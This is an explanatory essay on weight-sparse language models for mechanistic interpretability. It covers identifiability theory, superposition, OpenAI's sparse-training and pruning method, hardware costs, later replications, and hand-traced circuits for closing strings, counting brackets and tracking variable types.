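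*Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (Moran, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar result without any dynamics. In its model, each observed feature depends on only a few of the factors. The factors are identifiable if each has at least two "anchor features", which depend on that factor alone and in the same way. In a collection of documents, an anchor would be a word that belongs to only one topic. The anchors don't have to be known in advance, because they can be detected from the correlations between features. The factors may be correlated, which is more realistic than independence. *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (2026) lets the two anchors differ by a constant multiple, but each must then rise or fall steadily with its factor.

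To see whether these results apply to a sparse language model, we can treat its concepts as the factors.

| Condition | Does sparse language-model training meet it? |
|---|---|
| Observations determine the factors (Lachapelle and colleagues) | Doubtful if the activations are the observations, since superposition means more features than dimensions |
| Factors are continuous (both) | Often not: "inside a string" is either true or false |
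| The model fits the data exactly (Lachapelle and colleagues) | No: at a fixed size, sparser models predict text less well |
| The learned graph has no more edges than the true one (Lachapelle and colleagues) | Unknown, because nobody knows the true number |
| Connections distinguish each factor (Lachapelle and colleagues) | Not for concepts with the same inputs and the same uses |
| Each factor has two anchors (Moran and colleagues) | Plausible for concepts tied to particular words, but not for many others |

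A further difficulty is that the theorem of Lachapelle and colleagues concerns the number of dependencies between factors, whereas OpenAI's limit applies to the number of weights. A complicated dependency between two concepts may take many weights, so the model with the fewest weights need not have the fewest dependencies.

The anchor condition has a different problem. Almost any token can occur inside a string, so no token is an anchor for the concept "inside a string". Treating neurons as the observed features instead would require assuming that each concept has two neurons that depend on it alone. Such neurons would be monosemantic, so this would assume what we wanted to find out, which is whether sparse models contain monosemantic neurons. The two theorems show that sparsity can be enough to recover the true factors, but they don't guarantee this for language models.

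### Cheap wiring and human categories

The most direct objection to expecting human concepts is that the L0 limit favors circuits with fewer edges, and merging concepts sometimes reduces the number of edges. Suppose a model needs two concepts, each computed from one input, and both feed into the same three later units. If each concept has its own unit, each unit has one incoming and three outgoing edges, for a total of 8. A single unit that responds to either concept has two incoming and three outgoing edges, for a total of 5. With $k$ concepts and $r$ later units, separate units need $k(1 + r)$ edges and a merged unit needs $k + r$, so the difference grows with both $k$ and $r$.

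The merged unit may still represent a good concept. If the two originals are "inside a single-quoted string" and "inside a double-quoted string", the merged unit means "inside a string". If a fourth unit needs input specific to double quotes, the model can add a unit for them with 2 more edges. This design, which a programmer might well choose too, has 7 edges, still fewer than the 9 needed to keep two separate units and connect them to all four readers.

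But the saving is the same for concepts that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose the originals are "inside a comment" and "among the arguments of a function", and the three later units happen to suppress the same tokens in both places. The merged unit again saves 3 edges, and there is no everyday word for what it represents. It would be a real part of the model's computation, but not a human category. (A penalty on active units can distort categories too, as with feature absorption in SAEs, where a general feature stays silent on examples that a more specific one covers.)

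However, merging two concepts is lossless only if all later units use them in the same proportions. If a prediction depends on only one of them, the model needs a way to tell them apart. People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and the distinctions people have words for tend to affect what they write next. I therefore expect fewer arbitrary mergers in a model trained on varied text than in one trained on a narrow range of simple programs, but no theorem establishes this.

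### Computing in superposition

Superposition is another way to economise, saving units rather than edges. The toy models of Elhage, Hume and colleagues mostly store features and read them back. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) ask how far a network can also compute with more features than it has neurons. In their main task, the network must compute the AND of every pair of $m$ true-or-false features, only a few of which are true at once.

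The simplest way to compute the AND of every pair of features is to give each pair its own neuron, which computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. These neurons are monosemantic, but 1,000 features would need 499,500 of them. Alternatively, each neuron can be connected to a random subset of the features and be active when at least two of them are true. The AND of features 1 and 2 is then estimated by averaging all the neurons connected to both. Suppose there are ten such neurons, and one of them is also connected to feature 3. If only features 1 and 2 are true, all ten neurons have an activation of 1, so the average is 1. If only features 1 and 3 are true, just one of the ten is active, and the average is 0.1 instead of the correct 0. This error shrinks as the number of neurons grows.

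For $m$ features, the number of neurons this takes grows only as a power of $\log m$ when the inputs are not themselves in superposition, and no faster than about $m^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors, when they are. The logarithmic factors can be large, however. For inputs that are not in superposition, the proof uses on the order of $\log^8 m$ neurons. With natural logarithms and every constant set to 1, that is about 5 million neurons for 1,000 features, ten times as many as the straightforward solution, and the two need the same number only near 10,000 features. Fewer neurons may be enough, but the proof can't be used to predict how much superposition to expect in a small model. Hänni and colleagues caution that their results are asymptotic and cover only true-or-false features that are rarely true.

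They also prove that the ANDs can be read off a wide enough layer even if its weights are random. A researcher could therefore find a concept in a model's activations even though the model never uses it, which is another reason to require causal tests.

Under a weight limit, the number of edges also matters. The straightforward solution needs three edges for each AND that the model uses, two in and one out. In the construction with random subsets, a later unit must read each AND from a number of neurons that grows as $\log^4 m$. If edges were the only scarce resource, giving each AND its own neuron would be better because it uses fewer edges, and this kind of superposition should disappear.

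But units are also scarce. If each concept activates a different pair of units, four units can represent six concepts, and a later unit can detect the concept on units 1 and 2 by computing $\text{ReLU}(u_1 + u_2 - 1)$. Each concept then needs two edges wherever it would otherwise need one, and any two concepts that occur together produce at least one false reading. This trade-off may be worthwhile for rare concepts in a model that has run out of units. Gao and colleagues found some concepts still spread over several nodes, and suggest that a little superposition across small groups of nodes might be fundamentally advantageous. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves lower bounds on the resources such computation needs, so there is a limit to how much superposition can achieve.

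Gao and colleagues also suggest that the smearing might go away if sparse models were as wide as typical SAEs, which have millions of units rather than thousands. That would make sense if a shortage of units causes the smearing. But merging concepts into one unit saves edges however many units the model has. Widening a sparse model at a constant L0 could therefore help separate the two explanations, because superposition should decline while units that merge unrelated concepts should persist.

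## Training experiments: sparse and dense models compared

Theory doesn't settle whether limiting the number of nonzero weights produces units that match human concepts, so the evidence has to come from trained models. Gao and colleagues trained transformers with different widths and numbers of nonzero weights, then compared the circuits the models used for the same simple tasks.

### Training with few weights

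The models closely follow GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Most have 8 layers, 2,048 residual channels and a context of 256 tokens. OpenAI's released *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, in which the researchers traced two of the paper's circuits, has about 400 million parameters, including those that are zero.

The training text is Python code written by two language models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base. Of its 35 billion tokens, 10 billion are deliberately simple and repetitive, and 25 billion are closer to ordinary code. Gao and colleagues hoped the simple code would make interesting circuits visible in small models, but did not test how much it contributed. Some of their smaller experiments used only the simple code.

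Each training step has two parts. First AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, adjusts every weight using the current gradient and running averages of past gradients. Then the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the others to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights, and the embeddings and biases become sparse too. Suppose the limit is two nonzero weights out of four:

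$$(0.90,\,-0.03,\,0,\,0)\ \xrightarrow{\text{AdamW}}\ (0.89,\,-0.02,\,0.004,\,-0.025)\ \xrightarrow{\text{keep two}}\ (0.89,\,0,\,0,\,-0.025)$$

The fourth connection has replaced the second. A connection can return from zero because AdamW still calculates a gradient for it. But it starts every step at zero, so it has to exceed the weakest surviving weight in a single update. This may be one reason Gao and colleagues think their method explores the possible wirings inefficiently. They also tried a smooth penalty on the number of nonzero weights, but it gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity in a toy language task.

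Training starts with a dense model, and the limit on nonzero weights falls linearly over the first half of training, or the first 80 per cent for the largest and sparsest models. The learning rate follows its usual schedule but is also scaled in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L_0}$, where $L_0$ is the number of nonzero weights, so a thousandfold cut in that number multiplies the rate by about 32. Without this adjustment, starting with a dense model brought no benefit.

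The program also leaves at least four nonzero values for each neuron and attention channel, to reduce the number of "dead" neurons that never activate. Gao and colleagues are unsure whether they would use this rule again. It may preserve neurons that have no useful role, which would make a random sample of nodes look less monosemantic than it otherwise would.

Other design choices could also affect interpretability. Each attention head has only 16 channels, which seemed to make the heads more monosemantic, though the evidence is anecdotal. The model also has a bigram table, a dense matrix that adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the current token. Without it, the sparse weights would have to memorise which tokens tend to follow which. The table is exempt from the sparsity limit but is easy to interpret. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it has about 4.2 million entries,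 roughly ten times the number of nonzero weights in a 400-million-parameter model where 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero.

### Pruning the model to one task

Each of the 20 tasks pairs prompts that differ in a detail that determines the right continuation. In one, the model must continue a variable name with ".add" if the variable began as a set and with "+=" if it began as a string. In another, it must choose between reading and writing a file based on the file's name. In others, the right continuation depends on a single keyword, such as the "for" or "while" that began a loop.

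To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues give every node $i$ an adjustable number $\tau_i$ between $-1$ and $1$. A node with a positive $\tau_i$ stays in the circuit. The procedure mean-ablates every other node. The numbers are trained to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda k ,$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the task loss, $k$ is the number of nodes kept and $\lambda$ is the price of a node. At a price of 0.0001, removing 100 nodes is worth 0.01 nats, so it pays only if the task loss rises by less than that. Near the target loss of 0.15, a rise of 0.01 would lower the probability of the correct answer from 86.1 to 85.2 per cent, assuming that it is the same on every prompt. The value 0.0001 is only a starting point, because a search program adjusts the price and the other settings for each model and task.

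Ordinary gradient descent can't train an on/off switch, because a tiny change in $\tau_i$ nearly always leaves the node as it was, so the loss doesn't change and the gradient is zero. Gao and colleagues therefore use the true on/off values to calculate the loss, but calculate gradients as if the switch were a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. These gradients are biased, but they indicate which nodes to add or remove.

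Once the switches are trained, the procedure finds the number of nodes that exactly meets the target loss. It also fits a scale and a shift to the output scores, because the pruned models are often badly calibrated. For example, a circuit that always scores the correct answer 1 higher than the alternative gives that answer a probability of 73 per cent and has a loss of 0.31, about twice the target. Multiplying the scores by 1.82 raises the probability to 86 per cent and meets the target without adding a node. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether such a correction is justified in general.

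The search takes 256 pruning runs for each model and task, or 5,120 runs for one model across all 20 tasks. Results are generally poor at first and much better by the end, so a less thorough search would have produced much larger circuits.

### Circuit size at equal pretraining loss

The main result is that circuits are about 16 times smaller in the sparse model than in the dense one. It comes from one model of each kind, with comparable pretraining loss. The ratio was roughly the same at every target loss that Gao and colleagues tried, so the result does not depend on their choice of 0.15 nats. They could also make the circuits as accurate as they liked by allowing more edges.

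Some of this difference comes from measuring circuit size by counting edges. Suppose a dense circuit and a sparse circuit each have 10 neurons that read from 20 residual channels. In the dense circuit, nearly every neuron reads from every channel, which makes about 200 edges. If each neuron in the sparse circuit reads from only four channels, that circuit has 40 edges, even though it has the same number of nodes. Fewer edges make a circuit easier to trace by hand, but they don't show that the model needs fewer units for the task.

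Counting nodes instead of edges avoids this problem. An independent replication on simple English stories, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, measured size in nodes and found that sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker and less consistent reduction on the third. The advantage therefore isn't only due to counting edges, but these results don't support expecting a factor of 16 on every task.

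In the necessity test, ablating only the circuit's nodes greatly raised the task loss, and ablating a larger, more accurate circuit raised it slightly more than ablating a small one. The rest of the model evidently has no intact second route to the answer. A second route would have seriously weakened the claim that the behaviour happens in the circuit.

### The effects of width, sparsity and longer training

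Gao and colleagues also varied the size and sparsity of the models and plotted pretraining loss against circuit size. With the total number of parameters fixed, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but increased the loss. Making the models wider, with the same number of layers, improved this trade-off. Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same reduced both loss and circuit size.

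This result is encouraging because smaller circuits need not make models less capable. But it doesn't show whether concepts overlap because units are scarce or because merging concepts saves edges, since circuits could shrink in either case.

Greater weight sparsity also made the residual stream's activations sparser. These activations are rarely exactly zero, so Gao and colleagues measured their sparsity by kurtosis, which is high when a few large values account for most of the variation. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, whereas a channel that equals 1 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the others has a kurtosis of about 98. The increase in kurtosis suggests that channels became more selective, but a selective channel may still respond to several rare, unrelated things.

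Limiting activations directly improved the balance between loss and circuit size up to a point, but too much activation sparsity made it worse. Gao and colleagues say that weight sparsity lets a model have more active units at once before its features become polysemantic. Their evidence is indirect, because it is again a comparison of loss and circuit size.

Training on more tokens lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the pruned circuits larger. Perhaps each connection gradually takes on more functions when the number of connections is fixed, although Gao and colleagues don't test this. If the pattern continues in larger models, training them for longer will improve prediction but make their circuits more complex, unless the models are also made wider.

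### What the comparison controls

The comparison uses the same tasks, target loss and pruning method for both models, with settings tuned separately for each. Matching the pretraining loss rules out the possibility that the sparse model has simpler circuits only because it predicts code less well. The experiments with a fixed total size also separate the effect of sparsity from that of width.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation, in training and in use, than dense models of comparable capability. A dense model with the same loss as a sparse one is therefore likely to be smaller or to have had less training, and either difference might affect its circuits. A full comparison would require varying width, training time and sparsity separately in both kinds of model.

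The experiments also cover a narrow range of behaviours. All the models learned from synthetic Python, and the researchers wrote the tasks. Most of the tasks follow a short rule that a programmer could state. Small circuits for such rules are weak evidence about behaviour that has no obvious rule, such as matching the tone of a letter.

The settings also varied between experiments, and Gao and colleagues warn that numbers in different plots are hard to compare. Some models use learned position encodings, which seemed to improve interpretability, but most have none. The researchers also found a bug that made the embeddings and biases become sparse abruptly instead of gradually. They left it in because fixing it seemed to make the models very slightly worse. These issues don't undermine the direction of the main result, but the factor of 16 is not necessarily a constant of sparse training.

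### Concept units in pruned image classifiers

An edge count can't show whether units match human concepts. An earlier experiment on images measured that more directly. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, removed weights from a trained image classifier and counted the units that matched concepts at each stage. They considered three possibilities:

- Pruning might improve interpretability, because unnecessary weights obscure a simpler function underneath.
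- It might reduce interpretability, because a smaller network has to compress its concepts.
- It might make no difference until the network began to lose accuracy.

The classifier was ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained to name the main object in a photograph. In each round, Frankle and Bau removed 20 per cent of the remaining weights and retrained the network. Eight rounds leave $0.8^8$, or 16.8 per cent, of the weights, and ten rounds leave about 11 per cent.

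They identified concept units with network dissection, which uses images whose pixels people have labelled with particular colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each unit, the method marks the places where activation is in the unit's top 0.5 per cent, and compares them with the pixels labelled for each concept. A unit counts as interpretable if the Jaccard index of the two sets of pixels exceeds 0.05 for some concept. This standard is lenient, since two regions of 100 pixels each would pass with only 10 pixels in common ($10/190 \approx 0.053$).

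In three networks with different random starting weights, the number of concept units among the 2,048 examined stayed about the same until only 16.8 per cent of the weights remained. It then declined gradually, along with accuracy. With 89 per cent of the weights removed, nearly 80 per cent of the units that had originally matched a concept still matched one, and about 70 per cent of those matched the same concept as before. Slightly more than half of the original concept units had therefore kept their concept.

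So removing most of a network's weights doesn't by itself bring its units closer to human concepts, which counts against the argument that sparsity produces natural units. But Frankle and Bau's procedure differs from OpenAI's in ways that could matter. They started with a fully trained dense network and used its weights to decide which connections to keep. Then they reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training and retrained them. The procedure comes from *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), which reported that large networks contain small subnetworks that can be trained alone to perform about as well.

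Resetting the weights gives the network some freedom to form new representations. The more common method gives it much less, because it keeps the trained values and adjusts them only briefly at a low learning rate. But even after a reset, the network can use only the connections that mattered in the dense version. In OpenAI's method, the connections can change during training, so they and the representations can adapt to each other.

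The level of sparsity also differs greatly. With 1 weight in 10 kept, a unit that once had 2,000 inputs still has about 200 on average, so a concept can remain spread over many channels. OpenAI's models keep as few as 1 in 1,000. Concept units may change little at the milder level and a great deal at the stricter one. Finding out would require applying the same concept test to language models across the whole range of sparsity. Gao and colleagues' edge counts cannot replace such a test.

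### Why scattered zeros are expensive

A model with 999 zeros for every nonzero weight runs inefficiently on graphics processors (GPUs), because they do most of their arithmetic in components called Tensor Cores, which multiply large, dense blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the Tensor Cores perform about 989 trillion operations a second at half precision, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

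Scattered zeros rarely leave a whole block empty. At a density of 1 in 1,000, a block of 128 by 256 has about 33 nonzero entries out of 32,768, and the Tensor Cores have to process the entire block to use them. A sparse model therefore takes roughly as much computation to run as a dense model with the same total number of parameters, although it predicts text no better than a much smaller dense model.

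The chip's general-purpose cores can skip the zeros, but they are about 16 times slower. Based on raw speed alone, they should be faster when fewer than about 6 per cent of the weights are nonzero, but Gao and colleagues found that they were faster only below 1 per cent.

During training, the gradient for a weight matrix is the product of two dense matrices, and the program has to compute it for the zeroed weights too, since any of them might become one of the largest. AdamW's running averages take up memory for every weight, including the zeroed ones, and attempts to discard most of these averages made training noticeably worse. Starting with a dense model would also require a great deal of compute at a larger scale.

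Gao and colleagues think that many of these problems are tractable, but that weight-sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones, because even specially designed hardware would need extra space to connect any weight to any input. They doubt that anyone will train the most capable models this way. They aim to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Such a model might reveal patterns to look for in larger dense models.

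GPUs support one regular form of weight sparsity, called 2:4, in which at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero. In *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond*, Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues (2026) combined it with sparse activations in the MLP layers and made pretraining 1.4 to 1.7 times faster. Their goal was speed, so they ended training with ordinary dense steps. Even if the zeros remained, a neuron with 2,048 possible inputs could still use 1,024 of them, far too many for a person to trace.

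Better software may help GPUs handle irregular zeros more efficiently. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) introduces GPU programs that exploit these zeros in training and inference. The storage savings it describes for training come from intermediate activations, so dense weight gradients and optimiser averages remain a problem.

### Sparse language models in 2026

Other researchers have since trained weight-sparse models on different material, though with much less sparsity. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with about 416 million parameters that predict steps in proofs written in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. The models have the same depth and width as most of OpenAI's. Their five levels of sparsity range from dense to 90 per cent zeros, which leaves around 42 million nonzero weights. Training with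 three random seeds at each level makes it possible to separate the effect of sparsity from chance differences between training runs.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, trained a sparse model the size of GPT-2 Small on 2.9 billion tokens of web text. It has 26.8 million nonzero weights, about a third of the weights in its attention and MLP layers, and does not use activation sparsity. They compared it with a model they converted from the existing dense GPT-2 by replacing each weight matrix $W$ with a product $AB$ of two sparse matrices. They treated each intermediate value between $A$ and $B$ as a unit. After some further training of the nonzero values, the converted model had a loss of 3.44, against 3.45 for the model trained sparse from the start. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, less than 1 per cent as many, not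 counting the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2 originally.

Yan and colleagues then extracted circuits for four tasks. For comparing numbers and choosing gendered pronouns, the sparsely trained and converted models needed broadly similar numbers of edges. The other two tasks were completing the documentation of a Python function and identifying an indirect object, as in completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". On these two, deleting the sparsely trained model's circuits barely reduced its performance and sometimes improved it. Deleting the converted model's circuits reduced performance on all four tasks.

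This is a reason not to assume that any sparsely trained model will have separable circuits, but it isn't a fair test of OpenAI's recipe at its full sparsity, because a model with a third of its weights nonzero still has hundreds of connections per neuron. The model may also never have learned the two harder tasks well, in which case its performance on them had little room to fall. The converted model would also have had an advantage from GPT-2's much longer original training, even though the average losses were nearly identical.

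Another way to save computation is to make only part of the model sparse. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the attention patterns of already trained models sparse, and reports task circuits with up to 100 times fewer edges between attention heads and MLPs. Attention heads and MLPs are much coarser than OpenAI's nodes, and their internal weights stay dense, so we can't tell from the smaller circuits whether individual units match concepts.

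Scale remains the main obstacle for OpenAI's method. Gao and colleagues could not keep their models equally interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still describes this as a challenge. The Lean and web-text models are in that range, but they reached it by keeping many more connections per neuron. Neither combines varied natural text with the extreme sparsity that produced OpenAI's small circuits.

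## Case studies: circuits read by hand

An edge count doesn't show whether a person can understand a circuit, so Gao and colleagues worked out by hand what the nodes do in three of their pruned circuits. They spent roughly one researcher-day on each circuit, including the time to remove nodes that pruning had left in but that barely affected the task loss, and to check their descriptions of the remaining nodes with activation patching.

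According to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the string-closing circuit comes from an older model with 118 million parameters, trained by a slightly different method that used several limits on nonzero weights at once. The circuits for counting brackets and tracking variables come from a newer model with 475 million parameters. Each circuit describes how its model handles a whole task, not a single prompt, and Gao and colleagues say such circuits are often simple enough to draw on a whiteboard.

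### Closing a string

A Python string must close with the same kind of quote mark, single or double, that opened it. The task prompts contain an opening such as `print("` followed by some text, and the model must choose between `")` and `')`. Gao and colleagues included the round brackets because the tokenizer always treats `("` and `('` as single tokens, but may merge a bare quote mark with neighbouring characters.

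The circuit works as follows:

1. The embedding table records a double quote in one residual channel and a single quote in another.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels and write to two more. Channel 985, the "quote detector", is positive for both kinds of quote. Channel 460, the "quote type classifier", is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 looks for the opening quote. Its key comes from the quote detector and its query is a positive constant, so the opening quote gets a high score. Its value comes from the quote type classifier.
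4. The head writes the quote type to channel 83, which raises the score of the matching closing quote.

The text inside the string hardly affects the head's output. Suppose the opening quote has an attention score of 6 and 19 other tokens each have a score of 0. The quote then receives $e^6/(e^6+19)$, or about 95 per cent, of the attention. If the value is $+1$ for a double quote, $-1$ for a single quote and 0 for everything else, the head's output is about $+0.95$ or $-0.95$.

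The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The nodes are two channel reads, two neurons and two channel writes in the MLP layer, then two reads, a query, a key, a value and a write in the attention layer. Gao and colleagues say they are confident that this is how the model closes strings on the task prompts.

To test whether the query is constant, they also fixed it at one value on all the training text, which raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token. Setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. A constant query therefore avoids 82 per cent of the increase caused by zeroing it, but the remaining 18 per cent suggests that the query varies usefully on some text outside the task.

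The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Because so few are left over, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without task prompts, by following connections from one node to the next. That would be very useful, because nobody can write a task for every behaviour of a language model.

Still, the nine edges alone can't fully explain channel 83, the cherry-picked channel mentioned earlier, whose sign depends on the type of string that the current token is in. The channel returns to zero after a string closes, but if the query is constant and the key marks every opening quote, the head should keep attending to the old quote. An earlier string with the other kind of quote should also interfere with the current one, since two equally strong keys with values of $+1$ and $-1$ would cancel.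 Other edges, or other heads that write to channel 83, presumably prevent this. The circuit may fully explain how the model does the task but only part of how it keeps track of strings.

### Counting brackets

In the second task, the model has to close a flat list with `]` and a nested list with `]]`. It needs some way to tell `[5, 3` from `[[5, 3`. Gao and colleagues are "reasonably confident" that it does so in three steps:

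1. The embedding of `[` writes to three residual channels. A value channel in head 125, in layer 2, adds them up and acts as an open-bracket detector.
2. Head 125 has a query close to zero and nearly constant keys, so it gives every token the same attention. It therefore averages the detector over the whole context and writes the result to channel 1249, which Gao and colleagues describe as the list depth.
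3. Head 80, in layer 4, uses this average as its query. When the average is high enough, the head writes a positive value to channel 1079, which favours `]]`.

The threshold in the last step depends on an attention sink, a learned number in the softmax that absorbs attention but adds nothing to the head's output. If each of $n$ tokens has the same score $s$ and the sink has a score of $c$, the share of attention that goes to the text is

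$$\frac{n\,e^{s}}{e^{c} + n\,e^{s}} .$$

Because of the exponentials, a moderate change in $s$ can move this share from almost 0 to almost 1. Suppose the detector is 1 on an open bracket and 0 on any other token, $s$ is 200 times the average, and $c$ is 19. These numbers are invented, but they show how the circuit behaves:

| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Attention on the text | Prediction |
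|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.002 | `]`, correct |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.98 | `]]`, correct |
| Flat list after a stray `[` | 2 | 24 | 0.083 | 0.70 | `]]`, wrong |
| Long nested list | 2 | 60 | 0.033 | 0.0003 | `]`, wrong |

Lengthening a list adds tokens but no open brackets, so the average falls in proportion to $1/n$. The list in the last row is still nested, but it has a lower average than the short flat list.

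### Two failures predicted from the circuit

The two wrong predictions in the table correspond to real attacks. Gao and colleagues preceded a flat list with a code comment that read "Don't get distracted:", followed by an unmatched open bracket, and the model closed the list with `]]`. They also gave the unpruned model nested lists of increasing length, up to about 70 elements. The activation of channel 1249 fell from roughly 0.275 to 0.1, and on the longer lists the model wrongly predicted `]`. They call this "context dilution".

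These results are better evidence for the circuit than a plausible label because they tested a prediction that could have failed on new inputs. A label chosen after looking at the activations is bound to fit them to some extent. For example, channel 1249 has higher values in nested lists on short prompts, which fits "list depth" and "open brackets as a share of all tokens" equally well. The two descriptions differ on long lists, where the depth stays the same but the share falls, and the model behaved as the second description predicts.

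The comment attack is less informative than the dilution attack because it doesn't distinguish averaging from counting. A model that counted brackets perfectly, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket, would also fail the comment attack unless it knew to ignore comments. But it would withstand the dilution attack, because a long list wouldn't make it lose count.

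In a later version of the paper, Gao and colleagues add that the dilution attack also works on dense models of similar capability. They take this as evidence that the weakness isn't unique to weight-sparse models. If dense models also average over brackets, the sparse circuit helps explain ordinary models too. But small models trained on short pieces of code may simply be bad at long nested lists, whatever mechanism they use. In that case, a researcher could have predicted the failure without knowing the circuit, and the successful prediction would be weaker evidence for the circuit.

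The close match between the model's errors and the activation of channel 1249 counts against this more mundane explanation. A direct test would be to give the model a long nested list, restore channel 1249 to its value on a short one, and see whether the model predicts `]]` again. If it did, the falling average would be causing the error, not just accompanying it. The circuit also implies that the model might mistake a flat list for a nested one in a very short context, where the share of open brackets is high. Gao and colleagues don't report testing for either effect.

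Testing predictions on the full model also helps catch errors introduced by pruning. The replication *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes pruned circuits that were easy to read but did not correctly predict how the full model would complete new prompts. Good labels for the pruned model's nodes would not have revealed this mismatch.

### Simplifying the bracket circuit

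Gao and colleagues simplified the pruned bracket circuit to get the version described above, which has 7 nodes and 4 edges. They removed some components and multiplied the activations of two remaining nodes by constants to compensate. The pruning program cannot rescale individual nodes.

Attention layer 3 also writes to channel 1249. One of its heads does much the same thing as head 125, and another copies the existing value, so together they appear to amplify it. To test whether layer 3 adds any new information to this channel, its contribution was replaced with a linear function of what layer 2 writes. This raised the loss over the training text by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when the contribution was set to zero. A similar replacement for the final MLP layer, which strengthens the signal from channel 1079, raised the loss by 0.000058, compared with 0.000269 for zero ablation.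 In both cases, the linear replacement avoided roughly four-fifths of the loss increase caused by zero ablation.

Rescaling can be misleading because two nodes may look redundant on one task while carrying different information elsewhere. Suppose the model stores two concepts, $A$ and $B$, in two nodes:

$$u = A + B, \qquad v = A - B .$$

A later unit adds the nodes $u = A + B$ and $v = A - B$ and gets $2A$. If $B$ never occurs in the task prompts, $u$ and $v$ are always equal there, so a researcher could delete $v$, double $u$ and get the same answers with one node fewer. The remaining node would seem to detect only $A$. But on text that contains $B$, doubling $u$ gives $2A + 2B$, and the circuit fails because $u$ holds both concepts in superposition.

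Gao and colleagues mention this danger and guarded against it mainly by comparing the nodes on the whole training distribution, where a concept missing from the task would show up. The contributions of layers 2 and 3 to channel 1249 were highly correlated there as well as on the task prompts. This makes harmless redundancy the more likely explanation, although the linear replacements did not recover all of the loss.

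The circuit's six main channels have 283 edges connecting them to the rest of the network. The parts left out of the description, 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7, have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues say this circuit would probably be difficult to trace without task prompts. It is easy to explain once found, but someone starting from all 1,500 edges would have little reason to pick out the right four edges.

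### Tracking the type of a variable

In the third task, a variable called `current` starts as either an empty set or an empty string. Several lines later, the model must follow the name with `.add` if it is a set or `+=` if it is a string. The token after the equals sign, `set()` or `""`, shows the type but doesn't contain the variable's name, so a later head that searches for `current` would not find it.

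Gao and colleagues believe the model solves this in two steps. In the assignment, a head in layer 4 copies the embedding of `current` to the position of the `set()` or `""` token. That position then holds both the variable's name and its type. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name as its query, attends to the position whose key contains the same name, and copies the type to the new position. Later layers use the type to predict the continuation.

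A programmer might do the same, attaching a name to a value and then looking up the value by name. The overall algorithm is understandable, but the individual nodes are less clear. The circuit uses four query-key channels and three value channels, and the layer 6 head needs three query-key channels to match a single name. Gao and colleagues give it as an example of a circuit that is not perfectly disentangled into individually interpretable activations.

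One reason may be that a head has only 16 query-key channels in most of these models, far fewer than the number of possible variable names. A head that handles many names has to represent them as combinations of channels, so each channel will respond to several names. The task doesn't test this, because the variable is always called `current`. A harder version among the 20 tasks varies the name, but Gao and colleagues did not trace its circuit by hand.

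The seven channels have 100 edges in total. Gao and colleagues again think the circuit may be hard to understand without task prompts. OpenAI describes such explanations as partial but able to predict the model's behaviour, though the published predictions on unusual inputs concern only the bracket circuit.

| | Closing strings | Counting brackets | Tracking a type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (total parameters) | 118 million | 475 million | 475 million |
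| Main components | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 6 channels | 7 attention channels |
| Edges on these components | 41 | 283 | 100 |
| Average edges per component | 10 | 47 | 14 |
| Further edges on omitted parts | none reported | 1,217 | none reported |
| Traceable without task prompts? | Probably | Unlikely | Perhaps not |

In the table, circuits appear harder to trace as tasks become more complex, but three circuits from two differently trained models are too few to establish this. The number of edges per component has no simple relation to task difficulty. A channel that detects open brackets might have many connections because brackets are useful for many predictions in Python.

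### How closely the nodes match concepts

Several nodes in these circuits closely match concepts a programmer would recognise, such as an opening quote, the type of a quote or an open bracket. These concepts are closely tied to the literal text, and the model can compute some of them from a single token. A more impressive example is the channel that encodes which type of string the current token is in, because its value depends on a quote that may be many tokens away.

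The parts match human concepts less well outside the task prompts, where only some nodes in the string circuit keep exactly one meaning. The match is also weaker in harder tasks, where concepts are often spread over several nodes. Gao and colleagues don't report how often this happens in sparse or dense models.

They suggest three reasons why some nodes remain polysemantic: the model may have too few units, a little superposition may be useful, and weight sparsity alone might not be enough to remove superposition. They think a weight-sparse mixture-of-experts model, which would use only some of its weights on each token, could have more nonzero weights in total before unrelated computations begin to overlap.

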